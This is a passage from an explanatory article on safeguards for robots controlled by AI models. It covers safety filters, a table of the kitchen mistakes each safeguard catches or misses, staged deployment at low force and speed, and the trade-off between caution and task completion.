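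Agarwal's filter also relies on a vision-language model to name the object that needs protection. In 6 of 624 attempts, the model named the wrong object and the filter guarded that instead, so the filter still depended partly on a model's output. When no command satisfied the inequality, the system carried out the VLA's original command. Parma and colleagues have their robot brake as hard as it can in that case, which is much better for an arm on a fixed base but could topple a humanoid.

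### What still gets through

The table applies the safeguards to mistakes from the earlier kitchen examples, assuming that each safeguard has an accurate model of the body.

| Mistake | Geometric plan check | Distance rule | Force limit | Safety filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot drives down the step | Catches it if the map includes the drop | Helps only if the scanner detects a person below | Misses it, because gravity does the damage | Catches it if the edge bounds the safe set |
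| Strong robot pulls the cabinet off the wall | Misses it | Can keep people away, but doesn't save the cabinet | Catches it if the limit is below what the screws can bear | Catches it only if the safe set limits force |
| Steel clamp hands somebody a hot pan | Misses it | Prevents it only by preventing every handover | Misses it | Misses it without a temperature reading |
| Robot drives off while somebody lifts tea from its tray | Misses it | Catches it if the robot must stay still near people | Misses it | Probably misses it, since driving away increases the distance |
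| Robot looks for a cloth while oil starts to smoke | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

Almost none of these safeguards would prevent the hot pan from burning someone, because a gentle, well-aimed handover burns the person just as badly. A heat sensor and a rule against handing over anything too hot would prevent it, but somebody has to think of that rule first. The safeguards don't help with the smoking oil because they can block, slow or adjust a movement, but can't supply one that the planner wrongly ruled out.

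### Introducing a new body

Since every safeguard has gaps, engineers can also arrange for the first mistakes to happen where they do little harm. For the two-armed robot, this might take four stages:

1. The robot works at low force and speed in a fenced area, with dummy hands in place of people.
2. Trained staff work beside it at the same force and speed, with a stop button.
3. The robot does a short list of jobs at normal speed in one building, and staff log every stop and intervention.
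4. The robot moves to other buildings and jobs, each after its own trials.

Low force helps because it reduces the harm of a failure even when nobody knows how likely failure is. Suppose one attempt in ten fails, and a failure has a harm score of 50 at full force but 2 at low force. The expected harm per attempt is then 5 at full force and 0.2 at low force, and only the low-force value is below the limit of 1 used for the kitchen robots.

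Low speed gives the supervisor time to stop the robot. If the supervisor takes 0.75 seconds to press the stop button, a robot moving at 1 meter per second travels 75 centimeters in that time. At 0.25 meters per second, the standard's maximum for reduced speed, it travels about 19 centimeters.

But clean trials at low force are only weak evidence that a robot is safe at high force. A robot with a higher force limit has, in effect, a different body. It can now pull the cabinet off the wall, so the count of clean trials should restart from zero with each increase.

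Commercial pressure works against slow stages. According to Xinhua, a Chinese program launched in June 2026 aims to validate humanoids and regularly deploy them in representative settings by the end of the year, with the capacity to deploy them on the scale of 10,000. The mandatory safety standards will not exist by then.

### The price of caution

A cautious safety rule can prevent a robot from doing most of its work. Parma and colleagues simulated a robot working near people for 15,000 seconds, just over four hours. Under the usual separation rule, which assumes that a person keeps walking toward the robot at a constant speed, it completed 41 laps of its task. With a filter that also used the person's measured acceleration, it completed 789 laps, although it missed about 7 percent of the points on its route. In a physical test of this filter, the robot sometimes couldn't reverse quickly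 enough and briefly kept moving toward the person inside the minimum distance. The filter may therefore have gained some of the extra laps by making the robot less safe.

Filters also leave tasks unfinished. In Agarwal's simulations, the share of attempts that avoided the object but failed the task rose from 1.5 to 21.9 percent with a filter. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested two VLAs on a real arm with an obstacle in its way. The arm hit the obstacle every time until a filter was added, which prevented every collision. But task success fell in three of the four combinations of model and task, in one case from 45 to 5 percent, because the filter pushed the arm into positions that the models' training didn't cover.

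This drawback is partly avoidable. When Huang and colleagues retrained the models on demonstrations that took several routes, the filtered arm succeeded in 65 to 90 percent of attempts. The filter was still necessary, because without it one of the retrained models collided in 20 to 35 percent of attempts with familiar obstacles, and more often with unfamiliar ones.

Calls for help take up people's attention. Suppose a robot makes 200 decisions a day, two of which need a person, and it asks about those two and about 10 percent of the rest. About 20 of its 22 calls are needless. Somebody who has approved 20 needless requests may approve the next one without looking, and even KnowNo's guarantee holds only if the person answers correctly. It makes more sense for the robot to ask according to the possible harm, so that it always asks before handing over a pan from the stove but rarely before handing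 over a towel.

Stopping partway through a task can also be dangerous. Agarwal's simulated arm could safely stop next to a bottle. But if the two-armed robot is holding a pan of oil over a flame and stops because somebody has walked into its protective zone, the oil keeps getting hotter. Its designers need to give it a way to turn off the burner or slowly move the pan aside before it stops.
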